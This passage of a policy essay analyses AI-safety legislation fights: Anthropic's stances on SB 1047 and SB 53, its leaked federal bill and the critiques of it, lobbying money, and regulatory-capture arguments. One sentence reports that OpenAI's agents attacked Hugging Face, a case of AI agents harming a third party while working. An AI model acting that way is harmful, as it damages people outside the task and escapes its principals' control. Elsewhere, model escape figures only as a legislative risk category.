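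On the same day, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain of this. Weeks earlier it had offered its support only if legislators amended the bill. It wanted them to drop a planned state regulator and to stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had happened. Anthropic got many of its amendments, and described the result as halfway between its version and the original.

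Anthropic got the bill softened and then gave it lukewarm support, which was more than OpenAI, Google or Meta gave. Newsom vetoed it anyway, partly because it regulated only the largest models. Anthropic's defenders say the bill had no chance of passing without the changes. But Anthropic wanted to limit enforcement before a disaster, and that kind of enforcement matters most to people who think the disaster could be extinction.

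Wiener asked for less in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic's position was clearly better for the bill, but the company had little to change because it already published most of what the law requires.

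Anthropic took a riskier position on preemption, in which a federal law bars states from legislating on the same matter. In June 2025 Republicans in Congress wanted to ban state AI regulation for ten years as part of President Trump's tax bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

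### Subpoenas and election money

Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin is general counsel, co-sponsored SB 53. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin described this publicly in October and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project.

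OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time. Kwon said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, and noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Encode said it had taken no money from him. OpenAI was entitled to ask about Musk, but messages with legislators about a safety bill have little to do with who paid for a lawsuit. A small organisation also has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand, so the demand could discourage criticism even if OpenAI didn't intend it to. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the demand didn't seem great.

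OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic have also financed opposite sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over state ones, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million that year. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety bill similar to SB 53. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta had its own political groups, with planned spending of $65 million according to The New York Times.

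Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and a person can want one national law without opposing safety. But the group he funded attacked a state law's author when there was no national law. By November 2026 Brockman was proposing shared limits on superintelligence, but his earlier donation did nothing to bring them about. Anthropic's donation fits its public position better, though the donation also gained the company allies.

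Anthropic also spends money on ordinary business interests. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In California, it spent at least $90,000 within a year on policies that favour building data centres.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation. The company said that transparency was no longer enough and called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. It then gave a few congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework, and Politico published the draft on 16 October.

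Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to examine each company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal court in Washington to halt the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

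Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. The draft would therefore replace much of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds the draft weaker in several ways. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what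 counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

The procedure for stopping a model drew the most anger. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but wouldn't have to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who was "viscerally angry", thinks the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law.

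The thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people attracted a lot of attention, but the draft of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June used the same numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Requiring the risk to be imminent is a bigger problem, because it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove that a model is about to escape.

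Hashim praises the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and automated research. Bullock likes that it would give evaluators better access to information. He also gives Anthropic some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", which he says is more than other frontier companies have done. OpenAI escaped similar criticism partly because it hadn't put its own proposals into a bill.

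### Cimino's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it limits state regulation, so a bill may need to include preemption to pass. The draft took its risk threshold from California law and didn't change the states' ordinary liability rules.

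Cimino also defended making the government go to court to halt a model. That power is substantial, he said, and the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to existing emergency powers for dangerous workplaces. But he conceded that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power, and that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds. Anthropic would rewrite the section on preemption to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and make rules about a company's ability to shut down its models.

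Mowshowitz replies that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of AI could be permanent. Even for workplace hazards, a court can temporarily halt dangerous work without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down at once, with a formal procedure that lets the company quickly challenge the order afterwards. This would let the government act before a disaster while protecting the company from a long and arbitrary shutdown.

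Anthropic had recently experienced an arbitrary shutdown. In June the US government used export controls to make it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Four months earlier, the government had banned the company from the Pentagon. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concludes that Anthropic is terrified of a president who can stop it whenever he likes. Bullock grants that someone who takes safety seriously might weaken these powers out of the same fear.

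That fear is reasonable, and it explains the court procedure better than greed does. But it doesn't explain why evaluators would need no licence, or why the draft would take away state powers that this president doesn't control. Bores points out that Anthropic's own June framework opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. By that standard, he says, the draft should have contained no preemption.

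### What changed in November

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in his November essay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Companies would have to:

1. assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents
2. submit to testing and audits by the government or by evaluators it has licensed
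3. admit embedded evaluators
4. wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one
5. meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities.

| | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | The authorities, through a defined procedure |
| On what grounds | An imminent catastrophe of three listed kinds | An unacceptable risk to society, or a failure to meet the standard for the model's abilities |
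| Evaluators | Register, but need no licence | Government testers or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit | None | 60 to 90 days, which the regulator can extend |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Federal law is a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

The position on liability changed less, since Cimino had already said the October draft preserved it. Amodei now adds that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from paying for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who had called the October draft unacceptable, strongly agrees with him on liability and state law.

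The new position addresses most of the October complaints, but it isn't yet a bill, and the June framework also looked stronger than the draft that came from it. "Most areas" could still leave room for a good deal of preemption. Democrats had won control of Congress from January, which made strict rules more likely to pass. Amodei was therefore risking more by supporting them than he would have been a year earlier, but he may also have been asking for rules he expected to get anyway.

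### Regulation for whose benefit?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a lot to each company it protects while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies lobby hard for it and the public barely notices.

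The theory doesn't require anyone at an AI company to lie. Amodei could sincerely fear extinction and still favour rules that Anthropic can easily meet. His company already writes the reports he wants to make compulsory and works with evaluators. If models needed certification before release, the first companies to get it would keep their lead, and a universal slowdown would protect them from the fast-approaching competitors that Michael Burry has pointed to. David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators judging Anthropic's rivals would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

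If this were the main purpose, the proposals should weigh most heavily on smaller companies, but many don't. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be exempt until it became a large company.

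| Proposal | Effect on the largest companies | Effect on smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and audits above the June thresholds | A minor cost | None at first, then a relatively large cost |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | Lose early research use of their best models | Gain time to study those models, if released |
| Power to block models | Most exposed, since theirs are the most capable | Less exposed for now |
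| Permission to agree on a slower pace | Protection from competition law | May have to accept a pace that others set |
| Export controls on chips | Weaker Chinese competitors | The same for American rivals, but a severe cost to Chinese ones |
| Overriding state AI laws | Fewer rules | Little, since those laws mainly cover large companies |

A company just over the threshold would still have reason to complain. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company taking in $500 million, but about 0.06 percent of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026 alone. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download might also struggle, because they can't recall a model that a regulator later blocks.

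The waiting period is the hardest item to explain as regulatory capture, because a company that relies on its best model for research gives up a lot by setting a new one aside for up to three months. The antitrust waiver is the easiest to explain that way. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, calls the plan "a cartel by any other name". In August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had opposed the industry's proposed self-regulator on similar grounds, saying it would entrench the top three companies. The New Indian Express notes a weakness in the capture theory, which is that companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

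The October draft fits Stigler's theory in a different way. It did little to keep competitors out, but it would have made enforcement harder against every large developer, including Anthropic. A company trying to hold back its rivals would have wanted a stronger regulator. The draft looks more like a business's attempt to protect itself from the government, and Mowshowitz concluded the same.

### "Agree not to build it"

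Sacks challenged the companies to agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Such an agreement would let them prove their sincerity without any law. According to The Indian Express, he added that making their restraint conditional on getting the rules they prefer would look like blackmail.

American competition law makes this harder than he suggests. It forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise by two rivals to withhold a better product could easily break it. The companies couldn't rely on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that such competition led to dangerous buildings. This is why Amodei asked for a waiver. The companies can be criticised either way, because Gomez can call an agreement among them a cartel and Sacks can call a request for government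 permission blackmail.

An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would also leave Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies free to continue. Amodei and Altman need a law, or at least a wider agreement, to bind those companies.

But competition law doesn't stop a company from acting alone. Anthropic doesn't need a waiver to extend its 14-day wait to 60, or to give up recursive self-improvement, as Coxon has asked. Altman accepts that companies can begin without a waiver or legislation. Competition law is therefore a valid excuse for not making the agreement Sacks describes, but not for failing to take the steps each company could take separately.

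Sacks also thinks that ordinary liability gives companies enough reason to be careful, and others add that customers will abandon an AI that misbehaves. The New Indian Express replies that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, not OpenAI's own customers, so those customers would not have taken the damage into account when choosing an AI. A victim can sue only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of the people who might have sued.

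### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

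Amodei welcomes the accord because it recommends steps like his embedded evaluators to the whole industry. Mother Jones scorns Trump's preference for self-regulation and cites the 2007–08 financial collapse as an example of its results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told the magazine in July that companies wouldn't change much unless government changed their incentives. These views conflict less than they seem to. An auditor inside every company would be useful even if nothing forced the company to listen. The accord does harm mainly if legislators treat it as a reason not to pass a law.

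### A weak law now, or a stronger one later

Advocates disagree more sharply about how much to concede for a law that courts can enforce. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan required audits by licensed auditors every six months and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In a commentary, LawAI, Bullock's institute, was more willing to see an imperfect bill improved and passed.

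Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would leave full power with the states until Congress has enacted and implemented a "truly strong" federal law. Mowshowitz would allow almost no federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI even then. In October he feared that Republicans would use their last weeks in control of Congress to override the important state laws and offer little enforcement in exchange. Bullock praised Anthropic's effort but thought new bills should go beyond the FRONTIER Act because public concern had grown so much since July.

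Whether to accept a weak law or hold out for a strong one depends partly on how likely the strong one is to pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak law would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point a year, starting now, and a strong law would lower it by three points a year, starting a year from now. Over four years, the weak law would lower it by four points and the strong one by nine. If passing the weak law rules out the strong one, holding out is better only if the strong one has more than about a 44 percent chance of passing.

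If the weak law also overrides state laws already worth half a point a year, it adds only two points over the four years, while the strong law adds seven and a half. Holding out is then worthwhile if it has more than a 27 percent chance of success. If Congress could pass the weak law now and strengthen it a year later, there would be no reason to hold out. This is why critics objected so strongly to Anthropic's draft, which gave the Commerce Department no power to update the rules.

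Three years is also a long time to freeze state law. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, according to Hashim. If he is right, a weak law passed this winter might still be in force when the danger it was meant to prevent arrives. But if advocates hold out for a stronger one and lose, there might still be no federal law by then.
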